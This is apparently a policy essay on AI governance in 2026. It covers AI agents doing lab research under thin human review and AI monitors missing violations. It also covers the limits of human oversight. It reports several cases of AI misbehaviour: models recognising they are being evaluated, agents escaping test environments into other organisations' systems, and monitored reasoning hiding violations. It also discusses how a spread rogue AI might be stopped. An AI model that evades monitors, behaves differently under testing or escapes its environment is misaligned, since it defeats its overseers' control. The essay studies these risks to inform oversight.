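The biggest change during 2026 was probably inside the companies that develop AI. The AI Security Institute (2026) described it in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice what the company paid its researchers, not counting shares.

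Most of these numbers are the companies' own estimates, and they measure activity better than progress, since six days of agents' work may include many failed experiments. METR, an independent testing organisation, tried to estimate the effect on progress from internal company data. It concluded that models are improving about twice as fast as before, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary on the letter. But people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November. Anthropic has not yet recorded a case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

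People check only a small part of what the agents do. ai-monitor reports that about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, and that people read about 50 of every 100,000 records an automated monitor flags. If Anthropic picks those 50 at random, they would show the share of flagged records that are real violations only to within about 14 percentage points. Picking the 50 most alarming might catch the worst cases but miss any that the monitor had rated too low.

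The companies therefore rely on AI to watch AI, and the institute's tests show that this is unreliable. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations sound acceptable. A related problem is that in 85% of test runs, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised or suspected that it was being evaluated, although the testers had tried to disguise this. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got out of their developers' test environments and into other organisations' computer systems.

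Burnham read the letter's main conclusion to a committee of MPs on 30 November. One of them, Liam Byrne, published the transcript as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute thinks that, if nothing changes, AI may improve faster than people's means of overseeing and controlling it, but says it is far from sure. It is also highly uncertain whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. Progress could speed up as early as 2027, or it could slow down if companies run short of computing power or new training data, or if AI remains poor at interpreting ambiguous results.

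The letter is firmer about safety. In it, the institute's leaders write that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. They also see no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. The techniques may still work, but if a government waits for proof, the next model may be released first. Burnham was less guarded than his advisers and told the MPs that the world was "at the tipping point".

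Governments may also learn about new capabilities late. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them, so officials who test only public models are testing older technology. Few officials have the means to do more. The US counterpart of the British institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV.

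### What people can still withdraw

Most of the strongest models run on servers that their developers control or rent, so a developer can restrict or withdraw one within hours. Exceptions include the copies of Claude that Anthropic delivered to the Pentagon and could not switch off afterwards. Even a developer that can withdraw a model will do so only if it wants to or a government can force it to.

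Governments can also still restrict the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips behind the most capable AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the great majority of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. If the Dutch, Taiwanese and US governments agreed to cut off a developer, it would struggle to replace its supply. The chips it already had would keep working, however, and smuggling and China's own chip industry will weaken this control over time.

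The drones in Zaporizhzhia show the limits of controlling hardware. Nvidia also makes the Jetson Orin, which it does not sell to Russia. But it does sell the module to students, programmers and start-ups, and resellers get it to Russia. An inspector could find a data centre full of Nvidia's largest chips from a satellite photograph or an electricity bill, but a pocket-sized computer costing a few hundred dollars can cross a border in a parcel. Banning its sale would also hurt people who use it to build farm robots or teach a class. Governments have almost no influence over who can fit a camera and a small computer to a drone, though they have some over who can train the next frontier model.

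Published weights are just as hard to recall, and their lag behind the models that developers keep to themselves matters most for the future. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different method, it put the average gap at about three months. The best open-weight models were still some months behind in late 2026. If a new closed model is good at hacking, its developer can limit who uses it, but hospitals and banks may have only those months to repair their systems before anyone can download a similar model.

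The gap between open-weight and closed models may be larger than it appears. Epoch AI compared models that the public could use, so the closed models that companies keep for internal work may be much further ahead. Open-weight models may also do better on familiar tests than on new tasks. Developers can still choose whether to publish each new model.

### Stopping a rogue AI after it has spread

If an AI system escaped its developer's control and copied itself around the world, governments would need a way to stop it everywhere. Vermeer (2025) assessed three possible ways to do this in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. He chose methods with global reach that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

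The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field inside it to a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight back. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

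The second option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The big networks that carry most traffic could withdraw the routes that tell data where to go. Nearly all of them would have to act at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- **Addresses.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine are in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the more tractable approach. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
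- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and links within countries would still work.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt payments, emergency services, industrial control systems and armies. It would contain the AI but not remove it, so people would then have to find and delete every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

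The last option is to use other AI programs against the rogue system. One kind would copy itself and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, and another would find copies of the system and delete them. These are more precise than the other methods, but nobody has shown that they would work. They could also get out of control, since people would be deliberately releasing programs that spread from computer to computer.

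Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His study covers only the worst case, in which a very capable AI has already spread or is about to. He leaves out cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, which would do less damage and should work better while a system is still in one place. The study therefore supports early containment, but it does not show that most AI failures would be impossible to stop.

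Governments would also have to know who or what was attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, one group played US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. After the real attack on Britain's benefits system, the authorities still did not know who was responsible days later.

### Where control is still possible

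A control point is a place where someone could still limit or reverse the use of AI. It is *open* if a government or company could act now with a good chance of success, *closing* if that chance is shrinking, and *closed* if action would come too late or no reliable method exists. The premise that time is running out applies best to closing points.

| Control point | State in December 2026 | Reason |
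|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model that its developer hosts | Open | The developer can cut off access within hours, though users may come to depend on the model |
| Supplying advanced chips for training | Open | A few companies in a few countries control the supply |
| Deciding whether to publish a new model's weights | Open | The developer can test the model first |
| Keeping weapons that choose their own targets out of general use | Closing | Russia and Ukraine are testing them, but neither uses them widely |
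| Having people check AI's work on new AI | Closing | AI led 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, and people read few of the flagged records |
| Testing the strongest models before companies rely on them | Closing | Companies use them internally for months before release |
| Using the lead over open-weight models to prepare defences | Closing | The lead is down to months |
| Recalling weights that are already public | Closed | Anyone may have a copy |
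| Keeping small computers and cameras out of drones | Closed | They are cheap, have many civilian uses and pass through resellers |
| Stopping a capable rogue AI that has spread worldwide | Closed | The known methods are unreliable and would do enormous damage |

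## What is the case for waiting?

Many opponents of early AI rules accept that AI will eventually need rules. They think that governments will write bad rules if they act before they understand the technology, or that restraint has greater drawbacks than its advocates admit. Some of their objections are strong, though several apply more to particular rules than to acting early.

### Rules that miss their target

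The EU's AI Act nearly went out of date before it became law. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams. ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, had no single purpose, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act in 2024. If they had passed the original draft within a year, the law would have had very few rules for the most widely used AI in the world.

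Rules can also help the biggest companies. An audit that costs €500,000 a year is trivial for Google, but it could close a start-up with ten employees. Something similar happened when the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson and colleagues, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that within a week the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the supplier market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained most.

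Careful drafting can reduce both problems. Governments can define a weapon by its purpose instead of its technology, as they did with blinding lasers, and they can exempt small companies from audits. Johnson and colleagues also found that the overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though not among advertising suppliers. Waiting also does not protect small companies from the cost of chips, which already keeps almost everyone out of frontier AI.

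### Existing law

The United States and Russia say that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. They are right that it applies. An army that sends a drone it cannot aim into a crowded market breaks the law whether or not it has signed a treaty on AI. Both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. A defence ministry can revise guidelines in months, while amending a treaty can take years. Existing law also applies to civilian AI, and an employer who uses a program that rejects women can already face a discrimination claim.

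But general law requires commanders to take feasible precautions without specifying how long a weapon may search for a target by itself, or whether a person must check what it finds. In September 2026, American and Russian delegates in Geneva spent about 15 hours amending a draft text. They removed a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. If existing law already requires that check, they would have given up little by keeping it in the text. If it does not, existing law is not enough for anyone who thinks the check is necessary. The two countries may have worried that a strict rule would stop a ship's gun from defending the ship, but diplomats could have written an exception for that.

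Most governments want something more specific. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Existing law can also work too slowly. Robodebt had no proper legal basis, but the Australian government did not concede this in court until November 2019, years after it sent the first wrong bills. Claimants could at least get their money back, but no AI company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed a million people, so the threat of a lawsuit is a poor substitute for prevention.

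### Competition with China

If one country slows down and its rival builds the same system a few months later, the world is hardly any safer and the cautious country has lost its lead. President Trump made a blunt version of this argument in September 2026 when he played down calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

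A simple game with invented numbers helps to show when this reasoning works. Two countries can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 6. If one races alone, it gains 8 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each gains 4. But each country that races also adds a probability r of a disaster that costs both countries 100. One country's expected result is then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
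|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −100r |
| Race | 8 − 100r | 4 − 200r |

If r is below 2%, a country does better by racing, no matter what its rival does. If r is above 4%, it does better by holding back even if its rival races, because the danger added by its own racing outweighs the benefit. Between 2% and 4%, each country wants to do whatever the other does. An agreement is easiest to keep in that range, because neither side wants to cheat as long as it can see that the other is not cheating. Below 2%, both would still gain from an agreement, but they would need penalties as well as inspections.

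Whether to race therefore depends heavily on how dangerous racing is, and governments disagree about that. A government that thinks the risk is tiny will race even if the risk frightens its rival.

The Trump administration opposes binding limits, but it has asked companies to restrain themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to ‘self-police’*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord allows for its measures to become law later, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out.

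In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He and President Xi Jinping reached an understanding there about weapons, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described as an agreement that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA found no mention of the understanding in the written statements from the meeting, so it is unclear what either army must do differently.

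China presents itself as the more willing regulator. On 15 September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for safeguards against AI "getting out of control" to be strengthened promptly and backed the UN as the main place to agree on rules. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that Chinese authorities had just updated their national framework for AI safety. The day before his call, Guo had criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition" in response to American executives' calls for a slowdown, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

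China had some reason to be suspicious. In his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also asked the United States to keep advanced chips from China, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", Business Standard reported. Amodei wants to preserve America's lead and get China's help in slowing AI down, but each aim makes the other harder.

In Geneva, China was among the countries that supported or were ready to support a new protocol on autonomous weapons, according to RBC-Ukraine. This only slightly weakens the claim that China would never accept rules, because the definition China proposed in 2018 covered only weapons that nobody could switch off once they had started, and hardly any army wants those. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries.

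Trump's confidence is in some ways a reason for restraint, because a country that is far ahead has time for an extra month of testing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, said this confidence gives Trump more freedom to approve talks with China. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. But Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If he is right, the race remains a serious objection to slowing frontier AI or giving up a useful weapon, though it doesn't justify denying a benefits claimant an appeal.

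### What delay costs

People who would have benefited from a delayed technology are easy to overlook, because nobody knows which patient's tumour a program would have found. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and in some it saved over half a million more over several decades.

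Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar complaint about resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI. They think that slowing change can provide valuable time, but that protecting existing institutions can become a goal in itself.

Regulators can take the case for waiting seriously without treating all AI alike, because a mistake in regulating driverless cars is much easier to correct than one in regulating published model weights. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

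Delay could also lead to deaths in war. Automated defences can shoot down missiles faster than an operator could react, and more precise weapons might kill fewer bystanders, which fits Arkin's hope that machines will fight more lawfully. These are good objections to banning all autonomous weapons, but not to the ICRC's narrower bans, which would let a ship keep its defensive gun. Precision also saves lives only if armies do not respond by attacking more often. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths per strike and a commander orders three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half.

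Pausing frontier AI could cause or prevent an enormous number of deaths. Suppose a six-month pause delays a cure that would save 100,000 people a year, so that 50,000 people die. If the pause also reduces the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000, it saves 80,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people on average. The pause then looks worthwhile, but nobody can measure a change in risk that small. People could use the same arithmetic to justify almost any precaution, or almost any acceleration they think might prevent a pandemic.

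### Precaution in both directions

Some lawyers argue that states have a duty to act despite this uncertainty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) rely on the precautionary principle. In their version, governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if delay may have irreversible consequences. They consider this a general principle of international law. Combining it with the right to life, they conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They claim only that this risk is not zero, not that extinction is likely.

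Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the classic objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If governments must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, they cannot approve a diagnostic program that could miss tumours, but they cannot forbid it either, because doctors working without it could also miss tumours. The principle then rules out every option, including doing nothing. Sunstein thought it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and neglect others. For example, deaths caused by a new machine get more news coverage than deaths it would have prevented.

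This is a convincing objection to the strong form of the principle, but Sunstein supported special precautions against catastrophes, provided that governments consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. Druzin and colleagues also limit their argument to extinction. However, people fear catastrophe whether AI development slows down or continues. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, so he could use the same principle to argue against slowing down unilaterally. A government still has to judge which disaster is more likely and which it could recover from.

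### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument that there will be time to correct mistakes. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them, each of which takes time. A hospital that wants to use a better model must wait for someone to build a medical product, then test it, satisfy regulators and retrain its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They think keeping AI under human control does not require drastic policies, and that policies designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

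The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become so capable that earlier limits no longer matter. Slow adoption by hospitals would not prevent this, because the companies that build such AI would adopt it first. Anthropic quickly moved to having Claude lead research tasks, which suggests that these companies can change within months.

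Slow adoption also gives governments less time than it seems to, because they regulate slowly. The EU, for example, will start applying its rules on recruitment software in December 2027, more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had changed their emphasis. Writing with Rishi Bommasani, they still expected people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, but they called for "dramatic institutional change". Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly and are starting a research organisation whose work will include testing whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Developers have since released stronger models, so that result may already be out of date.

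In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should act soon, but mostly on the institutions that AI could damage instead of on the models, so theirs is not really a case for waiting. They call their aim *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer this to restricting access because rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that wants to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation has to keep tightening its controls. It might begin with chips, then restrict open-weight models, and end up licensing what researchers may publish. One breakthrough in cheap training could still defeat these controls, and a country that had relied on them would have no other defences.

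Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computer security. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, then largely gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Attackers can freely get tools that automatically find flaws in software, but defenders have gained a lot from the same tools because they have better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

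Resilience is hard to object to, but it takes time to build. A hospital may need years to replace old computers, while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Resilience and testing therefore work better together. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience has lost out partly because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government handles badly. Their examples mostly concern people who misuse AI, and measures such as better hospital computers would not protect civilians from an autonomous drone.

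### Between acting and waiting

Governments have options between permanent rules and no rules. They can pass rules that expire, rules that take effect only if AI reaches a certain level, or rules that only require companies to report what they know.

Expiry dates are the simplest of these, but they do not guarantee that anyone will reconsider a rule properly. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Its 1994 ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did nothing. Whether a rule survives its deadline depends largely on who wants to keep it. Temporary limits on AI would probably lapse, since wealthy companies would lobby against renewing them. That should reassure people who fear permanent regulation, but it also means a useful rule could disappear.

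A *trigger threshold* imposes duties only once an AI system passes some measurable level. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. That is easy to count, but as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may fall below the line. Regulators could instead test what a model can do, provided they leave themselves enough time to respond. If an ability doubles every d months and a government needs t months to act, it should set the trigger at:

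trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(t/d)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that would take a person 40 hours. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every five months, and the government needs a year to bring rules into effect, it should start when models can complete tasks of about 7.6 hours. If it waits for the 40-hour model, models will be able to complete tasks of about 200 hours by the time the rules apply. Tests can also miss the threshold, because some models can detect that they are being evaluated and may behave differently. It would therefore be sensible to add triggers that do not depend on a model's behaviour, such as the share of hospitals that can no longer operate without AI.

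Reporting requirements are cheaper and useful even if AI turns out to be safe. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and favours stronger rules, sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support mandatory incident reports. His *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* lists them alongside whistleblower protection and "kill switches". Such a requirement first needs a definition of an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked what would count as one for the US–China channel, where it might mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. If a law covered only confirmed breaches, OpenAI would have had nothing to report in May, when its engineers saw unauthorised traffic but did not understand it. One useful precedent is US aviation, where pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since the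 1970s. Those who report promptly usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional.

Governments can also limit how fast a technology expands while they gather evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this limit as an adjustable cap. They add that slower expansion gives people time to make the technology safer, as well as to learn about it, and their main results still hold when they include this effect. If nobody uses the extra time to improve safety tests or hospital computers, a pause mostly postpones the problem.

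American legislators have begun to combine these approaches. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, added self-improving AI to its list of catastrophic risks.

### Facts and values

Much of this dispute is about facts, and governments could do more to establish them.

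| Factual disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Will AI soon be able to do AI research by itself? | Repeated tests on open-ended research, and company records of how much people still do |
| How far ahead is the United States? | Tests of American and Chinese models on tasks that neither has seen |
| Can hospitals and agencies still give up AI? | Drills in which they work without it |
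| Do early rules entrench big companies? | Market shares before and after a rule takes effect |
| Would autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians? | Independent investigations of strikes, which armies rarely allow |

Better evidence would not end all the disagreements. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to delay a cancer drug to avoid a tiny risk of extinction, or whether a world led by China would be worse than a somewhat higher chance of disaster. They could also disagree about whether the company that wants to release a model or the government that wants to stop it should have to prove its case while the facts remain uncertain.

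Polls suggest that most Americans would put the burden on the company. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow AI down, while 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly, according to Wiblin. Some might answer differently if asked about a specific loss, such as a delayed cure for their own illness.

People's values can differ even more sharply over weapons. If an army proved that its autonomous drones killed half as many civilians as its soldiers did, that would largely persuade Arkin, but not someone who thinks a machine should never choose whom to kill.

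## Does putting a person in charge give real control?

A person with final authority over an AI system often has less control than that role suggests. In experiments, people accept some wrong advice from software and ignore a lot of good advice. In the field, operators have had too little time, poor information or superiors who would not listen. But some groups supervise much better than others, and the differences between them show roughly what a supervisor needs.

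### How supervision fails

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead a doctor to order a biopsy after seeing that a scan is clear because the software marked a tumour (an error of commission), or to overlook a visible tumour because the software marked nothing (an error of omission). The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

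Reliable machines can make automation bias worse, because people stop watching for failures they rarely see. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has been watching passively may also have to take over at the worst moment. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* recounts how, on Air France flight 447 in 2009, a sensor fault made the autopilot switch off and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died.

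Sometimes the person in charge has no time to think. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, and its operator has only moments to authorise it to fire. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) quotes a former operator who said this role "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to".

### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

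In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those least familiar with the technology had an estimated 19% chance of switching, compared with 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But some people who switch are correcting a wrong answer, so these figures are a better measure of reliance on AI than of bias.

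In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study, aged 25 or under, who had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the civilians had an estimated 18.2% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 8.3% for the cadets.

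The researchers suggest that military education explains the difference between the cadets and the civilians. That is plausible, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but it could also reflect when and where they surveyed the civilians, which was three years earlier and in nine countries.

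Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. The 702 civilians each played five easy rounds, and about four in nine rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,560 easy rounds with advice. The study's count is close to that, at 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

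Neither experiment tested for loss of vigilance. The AI was wrong about half the time, and the ten rounds took only a few minutes. An officer who has seen a targeting program get 500 targets right in a row might check the next one less carefully than these cadets did.

### Hiring, lending and the courts

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human supervisors stop an AI from discriminating. They recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. Some professionals worked alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or from an AI that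 favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following its recommendations.

The discriminatory AI still affected whom the professionals chose. Those working alone favoured women, while those using the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not fix bias by nationality. Supervisors can therefore ignore much of a machine's advice and still pass on its bias. In follow-up interviews, participants said they represented their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Telling supervisors to watch for bias may achieve little unless their employer wants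 them to find it.

Laws and official guidance often assume that human supervision works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on, based on research into how people work with algorithms.

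In several parts of the United States, judges have often overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they have tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were right about three times as often as they actually were. Some obvious remedies have had disappointing results. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

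Green does cite one better result, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a program that scored families for risk. They could also draw on what callers had told them about the family, which may be why they did better than someone who sees only a score.

### When checking adds mistakes

Green draws on a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations adopt automation because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

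Suppose a program gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those mistakes, but also wrongly overturns a share w of the program's correct decisions. The reviewer reduces the total number of mistakes only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

If the program is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes, review helps as long as the reviewer overturns fewer than about 3.2% of the correct decisions. If a better version is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.6%. A reviewer who was useful with the old version might therefore do more harm than good with the new one, even if equally skilled.

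This formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. Cancelling a lawful air strike is usually less serious than killing a family by mistake, so an officer who cancels several good strikes for every bad one they stop may still be worth having. That is less true of someone supervising a ship's defensive gun, because wrongly refusing to let it fire could lead to the ship being sunk.

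### The Patriot shootings

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly jets. In the first case, its computer misidentified a British Tornado as a missile. The operators could have overridden the computer but didn't in time, and both of the jet's crew members died. The Army then ordered its Patriot batteries off automatic mode. According to Breaking Defense, one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and a Patriot killed a US Navy pilot.

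Investigators from the Army Research Laboratory found that crews had trusted the automation too much. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, the investigators traced the crews' failings to decisions that software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and did not put most of the blame on the crews.

One of those decisions was to prepare for heavy missile attacks, in which waiting for a person to check every target could be fatal. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* explains that this required crews to trust the automated system. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft made tens of thousands of flights. A setting suited to heavy missile attacks was dangerous in these conditions, and a crew with seconds to act would have struggled to notice the problem.

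The second shooting also shows that an order is a weak fix for such a problem, because every crew has to receive and understand it. Requiring someone outside the battery to unlock automatic mode would have been safer.

### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, is the best-known case of supervision that may have been only nominal. One source told the magazine +972 that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp". According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* adds that the army allegedly knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Washington Times (2024) notes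 that +972's report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers.

The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the army's reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful. Both accounts could be true if some officers ignored the rule. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the outcome to how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. They make this point only in a footnote. Nobody outside the army has published records that would settle the matter.

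The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence officer who said that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all". That claim is doubtful for a list of this size. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, which 50 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in 25 days. A thorough check might take much longer than 20 minutes, but an army that wanted to spend more than 20 seconds on each name could have done so. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

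If such hurried checks happened, automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets probably caused them, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. Commanders create that kind of pressure and decide how much uncertainty to accept. Whichever account is right, the officer at the screen had much less control over who died than the commanders did.

### Robodebt

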